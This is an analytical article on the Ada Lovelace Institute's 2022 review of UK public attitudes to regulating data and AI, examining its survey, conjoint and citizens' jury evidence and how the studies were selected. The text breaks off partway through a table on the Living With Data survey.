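# "Who cares what the public think?": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 review of UK attitudes to regulating data and AI

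## What the review is and how it was put together

*Who cares what the public think?* (2022) is a review of research into what people in the United Kingdom think about regulating data and the technologies that depend on it. Aidan Peppin wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, which published it on 5 May 2022. It draws on nearly 40 surveys, focus groups, public dialogues and literature reviews. Its main claim is that these sources provide "consistent evidence of public support for more and better regulation". Peppin also warns ministers that deregulation in this area would not win public support.

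The Institute's mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, founded the Institute and helps fund it. Imogen Parker, then an associate director at the Institute, wrote *How has public trust in data fared over the last five years?* (Parker, 2021) five months before the review came out. She recalls that the Foundation announced its plan for the Institute while the government was setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a public body that later ran a regular survey of attitudes to data and AI. The Foundation's partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Parker also reported that the Institute's work with the public had consistently found people wanting strong governance, through regulation and legislation, so the Institute already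 held the position that the review went on to document.

The review is mainly about data, with AI a secondary subject. By "data-driven technologies" Peppin means systems that work by collecting and analysing data, including AI, facial recognition and automated decisions. The review appeared about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody who answered these surveys had that kind of chatbot in mind. Of the 11 items of evidence under the main claim, only one reports a call to regulate AI by that name, made by some of the 22 people in focus groups that the consumer organisation Which? ran. Another item concerns facial recognition and other biometric technologies, and the remaining nine are about data or digital technology more widely.

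### The consultation and the roundtable

A government plan to change data protection law prompted the review. On 10 September 2021, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a ten-week consultation, *Data: A New Direction* (2021). It mainly concerned the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the Union. On the consultation page, ministers said they wanted an "ambitious, pro-growth and innovation-friendly data protection regime" that would also underpin trustworthy use of data.

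The consultation's AI section, *1.5 AI and Machine Learning*, dealt with Article 22 of the UK GDPR. This Article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ministers wrote that they were seeking evidence on reform "rather than making proposals at this stage". But they asked for views on a government taskforce's recommendation to remove the Article and allow such decisions on the basis of legitimate or public interests, subject to the rest of data protection law.

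The consultation closed on 19 November 2021 with 2,924 responses, according to the UK government's response (2022), so the review came too late to be one of them. It came out while ministers were still preparing their response. They published that response six weeks later, and in it they dropped the idea of removing Article 22.

The Institute had by then used a draft as the basis for a virtual roundtable, held on 31 March 2022 with people from universities, policy and civil society. The event was invitation-only and followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without naming who said it. Connected by Data, an organisation that argues for collective governance of data, published an account by a participant in one of the breakout rooms. The group had three questions: what researchers know about UK attitudes to regulating data, where the gaps are, and how to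 fill them together.

Context was the biggest theme of that discussion. Participants saw no single answer to how the public feels about data, partly because uses of data differ and partly because there is more than one public. They also discussed the gap between what people tell researchers and what they do, such as complaining about Facebook but staying on it. Some thought this showed resignation in the face of poor alternatives. People who had run deliberative exercises reported that members of the public often ask for rights or controls they already have. This is more awkward for the review's main claim, because a person who calls for more regulation may be asking for a rule that already exists.

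### The five findings

Peppin sets out five findings and attaches to each a gap in what researchers know.

| | Finding | Gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People support more and better regulation of data and data-driven technologies. | What they think "better" regulation would look like outside a few fields such as biometrics, and how they weigh its costs. |
| 2 | People want innovation with data, provided it is ethical, responsible and directed at public benefit. | What counts as public benefit, for example when a company makes money from delivering a public service. |
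| 3 | People want clearer information about what organisations do with data and about how to use their own rights. | What this would look like in practice, and whether more transparency leads to more understanding. |
| 4 | A trustworthy "data ecosystem", meaning the whole set of organisations and rules around data, is critical to avoiding a public backlash. | How to create one. Early research suggests that regulation is a key component. |
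| 5 | Policymakers should not put public concern down to ignorance, and publicity about the benefits of data will not raise trust. | How awareness of data uses relates to attitudes towards them. |

The statements about regulation, innovation and information describe public opinion, so a good survey or dialogue can support or contradict them. The statement about backlash is a claim about cause and effect. Peppin offers three episodes as evidence for it: the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users; the protests over the algorithm that graded A-levels in 2020; and the opt-outs from a 2021 plan to collect patient records from family doctors. The studies listed under that heading mostly measure how much people trust different organisations. Peppin accepts that they do not show how to build a trustworthy system, but still uses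 them to recommend that policymakers stop trying to "build public trust" and instead press organisations to behave in ways that deserve it.

The finding about ignorance challenges the deficit model, which assumes that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, and that information will win them over. Peppin grants that some studies find more support among people who are more aware of how organisations use data, but argues that this correlation does not show that awareness produces the support. Peppin adds that many people stay worried, or become more worried, after learning more.

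Peppin sees no contradiction between the public's desire for limits (finding 1) and its desire for innovation (finding 2). In Peppin's view, people can see that data may do both good and harm, and want rules that bring more of the good and less of the harm. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much benefit people would give up for how much protection, a trade-off Peppin calls under-explored.

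### How Peppin chose the evidence

The review's author, Peppin, calls it "a curated overview of credible research" and says he did not attempt an exhaustive synthesis because the policy question was urgent. He drew on research that the Institute had already used to form its policy positions and answer government consultations. The oldest study dates from 2014, but the vast majority date from 2018 or later, because Peppin judged that Cambridge Analytica, the growth of the large technology companies and the COVID-19 pandemic had changed how people saw the subject.

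In the review, Peppin uses "expects" to mean that people think something is necessary, whether or not they think it will happen. The finding that people expect innovation to be ethical is therefore closer to a demand than to a sign of confidence in the technology industry.

The kinds of research in the review differ a good deal, but Peppin does not rank them in the method notes, reasoning that the strengths of one make up for the limits of another.

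Many opinion polls use a quota sample. The polling company recruits respondents, usually from an online panel of volunteers, until they match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. This is slower and more expensive, but it lets them calculate how far chance alone is likely to push a result from the true figure. A result from a simple random sample of 1,000 people will fall within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. The calculation does not strictly apply to quota samples, because people who join panels may differ from people who don't in ways the quotas miss. That is a concrete worry in surveys about data and AI, since an online panel leaves out people who stay offline and may well have too few people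 who dislike handing over personal information. Peppin acknowledges part of this problem, noting that some of the surveys reached few people from marginalised groups, including the digitally excluded.

In public deliberation, by contrast, a small group receives information, questions experts and discusses the matter before reaching conclusions. Citizens' juries and public dialogues are examples. The Scottish Government, summarising research on such methods, describes participants as meeting a range of evidence and perspectives and arriving at informed conclusions. A jury can show what people think after looking into a question, and why. It is too small to show what share of the country holds that view, and after a few days of briefing its members are no longer typical of the country.

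Peppin treats surveys and participatory research even-handedly for most of the review. In the conclusion, though, Peppin makes the defensible judgement that the informed views people give in participatory research are "of more value" to policymaking than survey responses that lack the same depth.

A systematic review would have begun with researchers deciding which databases to search, which terms to use and which studies qualified. They would also have recorded what they excluded and why, so that others could repeat the work. Stockdale, Cassell and Ford (2018) set out to do a systematic review on a related subject, the views of people in the UK and Ireland on the use of patient data for research.

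For *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices* (2020), Kennedy, Oman and colleagues followed a systematic search of academic databases with a manual one that worked outwards from literature they already knew. They reported excluding studies of children, which they considered a specialist area, and studies of health, for which good syntheses already existed. According to the University of Sheffield, where Kennedy led the project, the core of the review was around 100 empirical studies from the previous five years. Peppin's review doesn't include search terms or a list of rejected studies.

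Connected by Data's account of the roundtable lists nine pieces of work that people recommended there. Four are in the published review. The five missing ones include two studies by Which?, one of them a survey of 1,700 Facebook users about data collection for targeted advertising. There may have been good reasons to leave the five out (some of the other three are hardly studies of opinion), but readers can't check those reasons without a stated rule for what to include.

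### What the selection implies

The number of studies is a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence, because many are cited more than once. The footnotes lead to about 34 distinct sources on public attitudes, while the lists under the five findings contain 48 bullet points. The annual tracker survey of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, appears under four of the findings, and the Which? focus groups appear under three. A flaw in one of these studies would weaken several findings.

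Finding 1 has 11 bullet points. Two are literature reviews, one by Kennedy and colleagues and one by Administrative Data Research UK, a body that promotes research with government records. Both date from 2020 and may include some of the studies cited in the other bullet points, in which case those studies are counted twice. Three more report the Institute's own work or work it helped to carry out. The other six come from five sources: the think tank Doteveryone, the CDEI (twice), the ICO, Which?, and a group of academics. Even these six are not wholly separate from the rest, since the academics' survey, *Public perceptions of good data management* (Hartman, Kennedy and Steedman, 2020), shares two authors with the Kennedy literature review.

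The Institute produced or co-produced six of the review's 34 or so sources: a survey on facial recognition, a citizens' council on biometrics, a public dialogue on location data, two publications on technology in the pandemic, and a set of citizens' juries on data in health emergencies. The report on those juries was still forthcoming in May 2022, so readers could not yet look up the evidence. Peppin co-authored three of the six.

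Helen Kennedy and two staff members at the CDEI, who commented on the draft, were also close to the material. The CDEI had produced or commissioned four of the studies, and the Nuffield Foundation, which founded the Institute, had paid for Kennedy's literature review. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The commenters were well placed to catch misreadings of their own results, but less so to judge whether the review relied too heavily on a particular circle of researchers.

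Peppin's defence of the approach comes from that literature review. Attitudes to data depend on who is using it, whose data it is and what it is used for, so a single study is unlikely to settle what the public thinks, and policymakers do better to look at many. This argument has merit. If a national poll, a citizens' jury and a regulator's tracker, with different questions and different weaknesses, all find that people want firmer oversight, their agreement is harder to explain away than any one result. But the argument works best when the studies are chosen without regard to their findings. Peppin drew them from research that had already informed the Institute's case for regulation, so the word "consistent" in the main claim is weaker than it looks. It describes only the studies in the collection, not the unknown number outside it.

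Kennedy and colleagues were also more cautious than Peppin's use of their work suggests. The review quotes their advice to look past headline findings and engage with the breadth of evidence. In the same passage, they go on to warn that methods and framing shape results, and elsewhere they ask researchers to avoid categorical claims based on headlines. Peppin also cites them for the view that fairer data practices require regulation. Their summary does list regulation among the marks of fairer practice, along with enforcement, safeguards, redress, honesty towards the public and personal control. But they point out that the GDPR already provides for some of what people ask for, and they leave it to future research to establish whether people want fairer rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

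## Surveys: what people say about rules, uses and trust

The most direct survey evidence that people want more regulation comes from Doteveryone, a think tank that campaigned for what it called responsible technology. The research company BritainThinks surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults online for it between 25 February and 1 March 2020, shortly before the first COVID-19 lockdown, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region and social grade. Miller, Kitcher and colleagues (2020) reported in *People, Power and Technology* that 58% of respondents thought the tech sector had too little regulation, 23% about the right amount and 2% too much.

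People can ask for more regulation in general without considering its drawbacks, so Miller and colleagues added a question that made respondents choose between two options, each with a stated drawback. Heavier regulation of all online services was the choice of 64%, "even if it makes it harder for smaller online services to make money" and leaves people with fewer services to choose from. The other 36% preferred lighter regulation, which would help smaller companies and widen choice but leave consumers less protected. In a similar question about content, 59% wanted more controls on offensive or harmful material, at the risk of missing something interesting, and 41% wanted fewer.

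Support for regulation therefore held up when respondents were told of its drawbacks, which most of the surveys in the review don't show. But the drawbacks were mild. Respondents had to accept lower profits for unnamed small firms and a narrower choice of services, not a higher bill or the loss of a service they use. The 36% is also puzzling, since only 2% had called the sector over-regulated. The forced choice had no option to leave things as they were, so people who were content or had no opinion still had to pick a side. Some who had wanted more regulation may also have changed their minds when told of the drawbacks.

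Both regulation questions were about technology companies and online services, not data protection law or AI. Respondents' worries suggest what they had in mind. Children seeing inappropriate material worried 84%, scams 83% and bullying 74%, compared with 58% for decisions made by AI, 40% for facial recognition and 39% for targeted advertising. Ministers were already planning separate legislation on online harms. Support for regulation in this survey could therefore reflect a wish for Facebook to deal with bullying, and is not evidence of a view on Article 22 of the UK GDPR.

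Asked who should take most responsibility for technology's effects on people and society, 53% named the government and 48% independent regulators. Only 35% put the government among the groups best able to influence those effects.

### Choosing between ways to manage data

In May 2019, Hartman and colleagues asked 2,169 UK adults from an opt-in online panel about eight ways of managing personal data. Each respondent rated four of them, picked at random, from 0 (poor) to 10 (excellent). A "personal data store", in which people keep their own data and decide who sees it, averaged 7.7. A new public regulator averaged 7.6, and an ID card for opting out of data collection averaged 7.5. Arrangements in which trustees, cooperatives or communities look after data averaged between 5.9 and 6.4. The existing system, in which users accept a company's terms or go without the service, had the lowest average,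 4.9.

The researchers then showed people two options at a time and asked which they preferred. The personal data store came first again, but this time the opt-out card beat the regulator. All three were at least 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than the existing system. Peppin calls the regulator the second-most preferred option, which is true only of the ratings, but such a small difference hardly matters.

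The wording of the options matters more. Respondents read about a "new regulatory public body" that would oversee how organisations use personal data and could fine them for misuse. Britain already had a body like that, the ICO, but the description of the existing system did not mention a regulator, which made present arrangements look less regulated than they were. A quiz earlier in the survey did tell respondents that companies could be fined under the GDPR, but many people do not know who enforces it. Slaughter and May's *Measuring public trust and confidence*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's 2020 survey, reports that 56% of that survey's respondents had not heard of the ICO. Hartman and colleagues, like the Kennedy literature review, leave open whether people want stricter rules or better enforcement.

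### The CDEI's conjoint experiment

Ordinary survey questions about data tend to combine who would hold the data with what they would do with it. In the CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), 81% of respondents were comfortable giving personal data to the NHS to develop new treatments, and 51% to companies to tailor products and services. These figures can't show whether people were responding to the NHS or to the treatments.

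A conjoint experiment can separate the two. Researchers build scenarios out of several features, vary each feature at random and ask people to choose between the results. The CDEI included one in its online survey of 4,257 adults, a quota sample questioned between 29 November and 20 December 2021. Todd Hartman, who had led the data management study, analysed it. The scenarios varied in five ways, as in this pair from the survey:

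| Feature | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the data | The NHS | Banks |
| Type of data | Basic information, such as gender and age | Location data from your phone |
| Identifiability | Averaged across the population | Personally identifies you |
| Purpose | Improve government policies | Create new products and services |
| Rules on explaining data use and keeping data safe | Strict rules | No rules |

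Each respondent saw six pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair in which they would be more willing to share their data. That produced about 25,500 choices. A single choice does not show whether someone picked option A for the NHS, the strict rules or the anonymity. Over thousands of random pairs, though, the NHS appears with strict rules about as often as with none, and the other features even out in much the same way. Respondents had to choose one scenario from every pair, so a feature that makes no difference will be in the chosen scenario about half the time.

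Respondents chose scenarios naming the NHS 69% of the time, those naming big technology companies 42% and those naming social media companies 36%. The 33-point gap between the NHS and social media companies was the largest in the experiment. The percentages show only which features make a scenario more attractive than the alternative, so they don't measure how many people would give the NHS their data. Respondents were told in the instructions that in reality they might be willing to share in both cases or in neither.

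Respondents preferred "strict" rules to "some" rules, and were much less willing to share data when there were no rules. This supports the review's main claim, and it is better evidence than a yes-or-no question because people were weighing rules against other features. The evidence is limited, though, because no version of UK law under discussion in 2021 would have left organisations with no rules at all. The realistic comparison was between "strict" and "some", and the wording of those two options was nearly the same apart from the adjectives. In the survey, stricter rules also did not make a service slower, more expensive or less likely to exist.

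The purpose of sharing the data mattered less than who would hold it. People were somewhat more willing to share data to identify crime, research treatments or help vulnerable people, but targeted advertising was the only purpose that clearly put them off. This fits poorly with the review's claim that people accept innovation on condition that it benefits the public. If public benefit were all that mattered, a good purpose should have done more to make people willing to share data with a company they distrusted.

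The CDEI explains this by saying that people interpret the same purpose differently depending on who has the data. They take "new products" from the NHS to mean better health care, but from a social media company they may take it to mean another app. If so, people can already guess something about the likely benefit from the organisation's name, and stating the purpose adds less. This is plausible, and comparing the effect of each purpose for one organisation at a time would test it.

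Hartman and colleagues found a larger effect of purpose in a similar experiment. People were about 15 points more likely to choose a scenario if it used data to benefit society rather than for profit. Giving individuals, rather than a company, control of their data had twice that effect. Public benefit seems to matter, but these experiments give no reason to think it matters more than who controls the data.

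### Whether existing rules are enough

In its annual survey, the ICO asks whether current law protects personal information well enough, which is closer to the subject of the government's consultation. In June 2019, 33% of respondents agreed that it did and 58% disagreed, almost the same as in 2018, according to the ICO's *Information Rights Strategic Plan* (2019). A year later, agreement had risen to 49%, according to National Technology News's *ICO survey reveals falling public trust in data handling*. By 2021 it had fallen to 42%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's review. Computing's news article *ICO* gives the sample and dates for the 2021 survey.

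The CDEI tracker's statement was broader, covering the digital technology sector as a whole. The UK government's *Public attitudes to digital regulation* (2023) gives the statement's exact wording and adds a second round of results from after the review was published.

| Survey | Date | Online sample | Statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | 2018 | 2,131 | Current law sufficiently protects personal information | 33% |
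| ICO | June 2019 | 2,259 | Same | 33% |
| ICO, from National Technology News | June 2020 | 2,150 | Same | 49% |
| ICO, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Computing | May 2021 | 2,102 | Same | 42% |
| CDEI | Nov–Dec 2021 | 4,257 | The digital technology sector "is regulated enough to protect my interests" | 31% |
| CDEI, from the UK government | June–July 2022 | 4,320 | Same | 27% |

The 16-point rise in the ICO series in a year is too big to be chance in samples of this size, yet the law had hardly changed between the two surveys. The pandemic had begun, and the wording of the statement may have changed slightly. Whatever the cause, the measure probably reflects people's general mood as well as their judgement of the law. The ICO also interviewed 80 people by telephone in 2020, and only 24% of the offline respondents thought the law sufficient. That figure is rough because the group was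 tiny, but it is consistent with the worry that online panels miss some of the least satisfied people.

In the CDEI's survey of late 2021, 31% agreed that the sector had enough regulation to protect them and, by Peppin's account, 30% disagreed. In 2019, by contrast, 58% told the ICO that the law fell short. Part of the difference may come from the answers on offer. The CDEI let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, whereas the ICO's figures for agreement, disagreement and "don't know" add up to 100%, which suggests that it offered no middle option. About four in ten of the CDEI's respondents took neither side, and only 26% said they knew at least a fair amount about digital regulation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. People aged 18 to 34 were much more likely to think the sector sufficiently regulated (43%) than those aged 55 and over (19%).

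The surveys can be read as supporting Peppin's warning that deregulation "would not achieve public support". Hardly anyone in the Doteveryone survey thought the sector was over-regulated. Even in 2020, when agreement that existing law was sufficient was at its highest, just under half agreed.

The claim goes beyond the survey evidence if it is read as a prediction about particular reforms. None of the survey questions on regulation covered removing Article 22 or any other change in the consultation. People can want more protection in general and still accept a specific relaxation, especially if it comes with something they want, such as fewer cookie banners. So few people claim to know much about digital regulation that a technical change might also pass without public reaction. The results also include an even split, so "consistent" overstates how well they agree.

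### Facial recognition and other uses of AI

Opinion varies far more when people consider particular uses of a technology. In *Beyond face value*, a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute about facial recognition, 70% supported its use by police in criminal investigations, 54% for unlocking smartphones and 50% in airports. Only 7% supported using it to track shoppers in supermarkets, 6% to monitor pupils' expressions in schools and 4% in hiring. The Institute says support in any setting assumed appropriate safeguards. Of those surveyed, 55% agreed that the government should limit police use to specific circumstances.

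These figures are good evidence for the review's view that people judge each use on its merits, and evidence against both a general ban and a general permission. They do not show whether purpose or organisation matters more, because the examples differ in both. A supermarket tracking shoppers, for instance, is a different organisation from the police and has a different purpose.

The CDEI tracker also included questions about AI by name, and the answers show how much the description of a system can matter. When asked about AI helping to decide which applicants get a job, 45% of people were comfortable and 49% uncomfortable, compared with the 4% who supported facial recognition in hiring. The technologies are different, and comfort is a lower bar than support. But the CDEI had also told respondents to imagine three things that an employer could seldom promise together: that a human would interpret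 the AI's recommendation, that the process would be quicker, and that the system's designers had used information considered unbiased in order to reduce the risk of unfair decisions.

Respondents were more comfortable with AI recommending web pages (60%) or helping to decide whether a medical image called for a cancer referral (59%) than with AI helping to decide on early release from prison (38%). Only 13% thought they could explain AI fully.

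### The data trust deficit

Survey findings are most consistent on whom people trust. In 2014 the Royal Statistical Society used an Ipsos MORI survey to describe a "data trust deficit", in which people trusted some organisations, such as the NHS, with their data much more than others, such as social media and technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds the same pattern in several later studies. In the CDEI tracker, average trust in how organisations manage data was 74% for the NHS, 66% for banks, 63% for universities, 46% for big technology companies and 33% for social media companies. The ICO had found a similar spread in 2019, when 66% had high trust in the NHS or their GP to store and use their information, compared with 15% for social messaging platforms.

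Reported levels of trust depend heavily on the question. Trust in social media companies was 33% in the CDEI tracker, 5% in the Living With Data survey by Kennedy's team at Sheffield, and 2% in a survey for the Open Data Institute, which promotes trustworthy uses of data. Such differences between surveys are not evidence of a trend. The ranking of organisations is far steadier, with health services at or near the top and social media companies at the bottom whatever the wording.

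Trust in government differed between surveys. In 2019 the ICO found that 55% had high trust in national government departments and organisations. In the CDEI tracker, "the Government" scored 44%, just below big technology companies. The wording may explain some of the difference, since people may think of a tax office when asked about departments and of the party in power when asked about "the Government". The low score weakens the case for treating distrust of technology companies as a mandate for ministers to control them. It is more consistent with support for independent regulators. Nearly half of Doteveryone's respondents wanted independent regulators to take responsibility.

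Stated trust also did not always match the choices people made in the conjoint experiment. The CDEI found that respondents were more willing to share data with the government than with other organisations they trusted about as much, and less willing to share it with big technology companies than their general trust in those companies would suggest.

### What people say and what they do

The gap between what people say and what they do, which came up at the Institute's roundtable, also appears in the surveys. Most of the CDEI's respondents used social media on most days, although only about a third trusted social media companies with data. In a survey of 1,001 people published by the ICO, 91% said they cared about their data privacy and 84% said they were willing to act to protect it, but only one in four had switched companies over it. Economists often trust the preferences people reveal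 through their choices more than the ones they state. On that view, people who keep using Facebook have decided that it is worth the loss of privacy, and a regulator who restricts it may take away something they value.

The usual reply is that people's choices are constrained. Miller and colleagues found that 47% felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite their concerns, and 67% said people like them had no say in what technology companies do. People also lacked information. While 94% thought it important to know how a company keeps their personal data secure, only 25% both thought so and found out before using a service. The CDEI and some people at the roundtable suspected that people were resigned. Still, people are not wholly passive, as 73% of Doteveryone's respondents had checked their privacy settings in the past year and 56% had used an ad blocker.

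This reply is stronger for some services than for others. Leaving a social network means losing touch with the people on it, so staying is weak evidence of what users think of its data practices. Switching search engines takes almost no effort, yet only 19% had used a privacy-first service such as DuckDuckGo, and 7% did so most or all of the time. Some of the rest may never have heard of the alternatives, but others probably care less about privacy than they say.

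Even where people choose freely, they choose among the services on offer. Someone who uses Facebook under its present rules shows only that they prefer it to no Facebook. They might still prefer the same service under stricter rules, which no individual can get by switching. Behaviour can usefully cast doubt on how much people would give up for those rules, but even their stated views on that are divided. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO's 2020 survey found opinion split on whether to exchange personal data for a benefit such as free access to websites.

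## Public deliberation and the effect of knowing more

Many people who answer surveys about data and AI know little about how the systems or the rules work. Public deliberation can show what people think once they know more. It also helps to test the review's fifth finding, that policymakers should not attribute public concern to ignorance. If ignorance were the cause, concern should fade as people learn.

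### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the Citizens' Biometrics Council from February to October 2020 to consider technology that identifies people from their bodies, such as facial recognition, voice recognition and digital fingerprinting. Much of this technology uses AI, so the Council's conclusions are evidence about attitudes to one branch of AI.

A market research agency recruited people from around Bristol and Manchester, aiming for 30 in each place. As Peppin explains in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), the Institute wanted a wide range of views rather than a statistically representative group. The agency selected people by criteria including age, gender, ethnicity, disability, work, social background and attitude to the use of data. The Institute paid them for each workshop. Some withdrew because of the pandemic and the organisers recruited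 others. In the end, 50 people attended most of the workshops.

The Institute also held separate discussions with people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, because earlier research suggested that biometric systems affect them disproportionately. Each group had seven to twelve members, at least one of whom also sat on the Council. The groups suggested topics at the start and commented on the findings at the end.

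Each city's group was due to meet over three weekends. When lockdown began, Bristol had finished two and Manchester one, so the rest of the work moved to Zoom that autumn. Peppin gives the total as 60 hours, which is probably the sum for both cities, since the original plan was 36 hours for each. A typical member may therefore have spent about 30 hours on the subject, far longer than anyone spends on a survey.

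Members considered news articles, academic research, policy papers and technology companies' own material, some of it summarised by the organisers. They questioned 14 speakers, including people from the Metropolitan Police, the ICO, the campaign group Big Brother Watch and the identity company Yoti. In the final workshop, small groups wrote recommendations on what is acceptable in the use of biometrics. Nobody asked the whole Council to agree on a list, and Peppin describes the result as "a range of conclusions" rather than a consensus.

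The Ada Lovelace Institute's review counts 30 recommendations, nine of them on regulation, legislation and oversight. (The Council's report prints 31, a few of which repeat each other's sentences.) Among the nine are calls for:

- a Biometrics Act, reviewed every year, with penalties that could include prison;
- an independent body that would license uses of biometrics and have "some teeth", like the Financial Conduct Authority;
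- an ethics committee with members from across society;
- no large-scale use of the technology until legislation is in place.

The other recommendations deal with data security, consent, transparency, bias and the purposes for which biometrics are acceptable, and they sometimes conflict. One group wanted 99% accuracy for police uses and at least 95% elsewhere, while another wanted 100%. Views on using biometrics for crime prevention were mixed.

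Nine out of 30 doesn't measure how much members cared about regulation, because Institute staff sorted the statements into categories afterwards, with feedback from some members. Members also asked for rules or an independent body in several statements in other categories. The Council is more useful for its detail. Surveys had found that people wanted "more" regulation, and Council members described the kind of regulator they wanted, the powers it should have and who should sit on it.

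The Council is weaker as independent evidence. The Institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it set up the Council. The ICO and two former commissioners responsible for biometrics and surveillance cameras, all of whom supplied speakers or spoke themselves, had argued that the law was out of date. One member said that "everyone, without fail" had told the Council that the problem needed sorting out. The Institute did take precautions against a slanted process: an oversight group that included the police, Yoti and the ICO advised on the evidence, and an outside firm evaluated the project. But when members asked for new law, they were partly agreeing with nearly unanimous expert advice, so the Council and its experts shouldn't count as two separate sources of support for regulation. The advice may well have been right, as the Court of Appeal found "fundamental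 deficiencies" in the legal framework for police facial recognition in August 2020.

### Location data, automated decisions and explanations

In 2021 the Geospatial Commission, a government body, and Sciencewise, a public engagement programme, commissioned a dialogue on location data, which is data about where people and things are. *Public dialogue on location data ethics* (Maxwell, McCool and colleagues, 2021) describes how 85 people met online in groups of up to seven for three workshops in June and July, and a smaller number attended a fourth in September. They heard from specialists in city planning, health, retail and public safety. Participants wanted organisations to answer to regulators and to the people whose data they held. One popular idea was a data protection rating like the hygiene ratings restaurants display. AI was at most a background topic in the dialogue.

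*The Consumer Voice* is a smaller study by Which?, with 22 people in an online community that ran for six days in October 2021. It covers cookies and decisions that AI makes without human involvement, two subjects from the government's consultation. Participants saw how AI could make companies more efficient, and many liked systems that suggest music or television programmes, but they were wary of the risks. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they regarded being able to challenge an AI decision as a "right not a privilege".

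Which? reported that people who understood the choice in a cookie consent banner found it a useful form of control, but complained that every site explained cookies differently. This gives reason to doubt that the public would happily trade some data protection for fewer banners. In the location data dialogue, however, some participants knew the GDPR only through these pop-ups and found them annoying, so people's willingness to make that trade may depend on whether anyone has explained the banners to them.

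In 2019, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute held two citizens' juries entirely about AI, to ask when people should get an explanation of an AI decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a majority of jurors thought AI decisions should be explained wherever human decisions would be. In some cases, such as medical diagnosis, jurors cared more about whether the system was accurate than whether anyone could explain it. People who want safeguards for AI may therefore want different ones for different uses, and a general duty to explain decisions would not always give them what they value most.

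In spring 2021, the CDEI studied the related question of what public bodies should disclose about the algorithms they use. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research company BritainThinks recruited 36 people, 32 of whom completed three rounds of online tasks and discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Almost none knew at the start that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the 2020 A-level results. When asked for examples of computer-assisted decisions, some suggested supermarket self-checkouts.

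By the end, participants had designed two tiers of information. People affected by an algorithm should be told, without having to ask, what it is, why an organisation is using it and where to go with questions. Everything else, including the data behind the system, privacy, human oversight, risks and commercial involvement, should be available on demand, most likely on a website. The review puts information about data and privacy in the first tier, whereas BritainThinks puts it in the second. Participants did not expect to read the second tier unless something went wrong, but they wanted it published so that journalists and researchers could check it for them. For that reason, BritainThinks doubted that publication alone would increase trust much.

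### Whether concern fades as people learn

In *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data* (2023), University of Sheffield researchers Taylor, Kennedy and Oman find that two kinds of project rest on the deficit model, the belief that information wins people over. Transparency schemes publish more information, and data literacy schemes teach people to make sense of it. The researchers also set out the main criticism, that such efforts try to improve the public's attitudes when the fault may lie with the technology or the organisation using it. They cite Ruha Benjamin, who studied Black people's involvement in health projects and described "informed refusal", in which people receive the information and still say no.

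In the Ada Lovelace Institute's review, Peppin cites the Biometrics Council, the location data dialogue and several juries on health data as strong evidence that informing people "does not necessarily" make them more supportive. The location data dialogue is an odd choice, because its participants did become more supportive. Just over half thought the use of location data was good for society before the first workshop, and three quarters did after the third. The share who thought it was good for them personally rose from a third to just over half. The drop in survey respondents, from 76 to 64, cannot explain the whole rise, because three quarters of 64 is more people than just over half of 76. Maxwell and colleagues add that support for a technology commonly grows during deliberation.

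But even after learning about data protection law, many participants still thought it did too little to make organisations act in their interests. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that lack of awareness did not cause these worries. Participants had become keener on location data but still distrusted many of the organisations that collect it, and these views are compatible. So the dialogue supports Peppin's view that concern isn't mere ignorance, but it is poor evidence that information fails to raise support.

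BritainThinks similarly found that people's trust in a public body's use of an algorithm depended more on the setting than on how much they already knew about technology or trusted it. People considered how likely a bad outcome was and how much harm it would do, and teaching them how algorithms work would change neither the likelihood nor the harm.

Concern can also come from experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that in the ICO's 2020 survey, 50% of respondents from ethnic minorities had high trust in the police to store and use their information, compared with 60% of others. A member of the Biometrics Council said that the police had abused stop and search for years, and that adding technology to it would not make young Black men trust them more. Learning more about facial recognition seems unlikely to resolve that distrust.

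### The Living With Data survey

Deliberation shows what happens when a few people learn a lot, whereas the Living With Data survey, which Taylor and colleagues analysed, compared people who already knew different amounts. The respondents were a quota sample of 2,000 UK adults, with extra recruitment from minority groups and people on Universal Credit, and they answered online in September and October 2020. The questions were about data rather than AI, especially the use of data in health, welfare and public broadcasting.

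Respondents took a quiz of 19 statements on what organisations do with data, answering "true", "false" or "don't know". They then said how far they agreed with ten opinions, such as "I support corporate profit-making from personal data".

To compare the two sets of answers, Taylor and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people by the pattern of their responses. Some respondents might say "true" to almost everything, for example, and others "don't know". Researchers choose the number of groups, and the software finds the groups whose typical answers best account for the responses. The researchers then study the groups and name them. Taylor and colleagues did this once for the quiz and once for the opinions. They tried every number of groups from two to ten, and none was clearly best statistically. They chose four each time because four groups were easy to interpret and large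 enough to compare.

The Critical group strongly objected to many uses of data and strongly wanted more control. The Cautious group held similar views less strongly, the Neutral group mostly took no side, and the Agree group agreed with nearly every statement, including some that were hardly consistent with each other.

| Quiz group | Share of sample | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
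| Aware (mostly right) | 25% | 46% | 31% | 9% | 14% |
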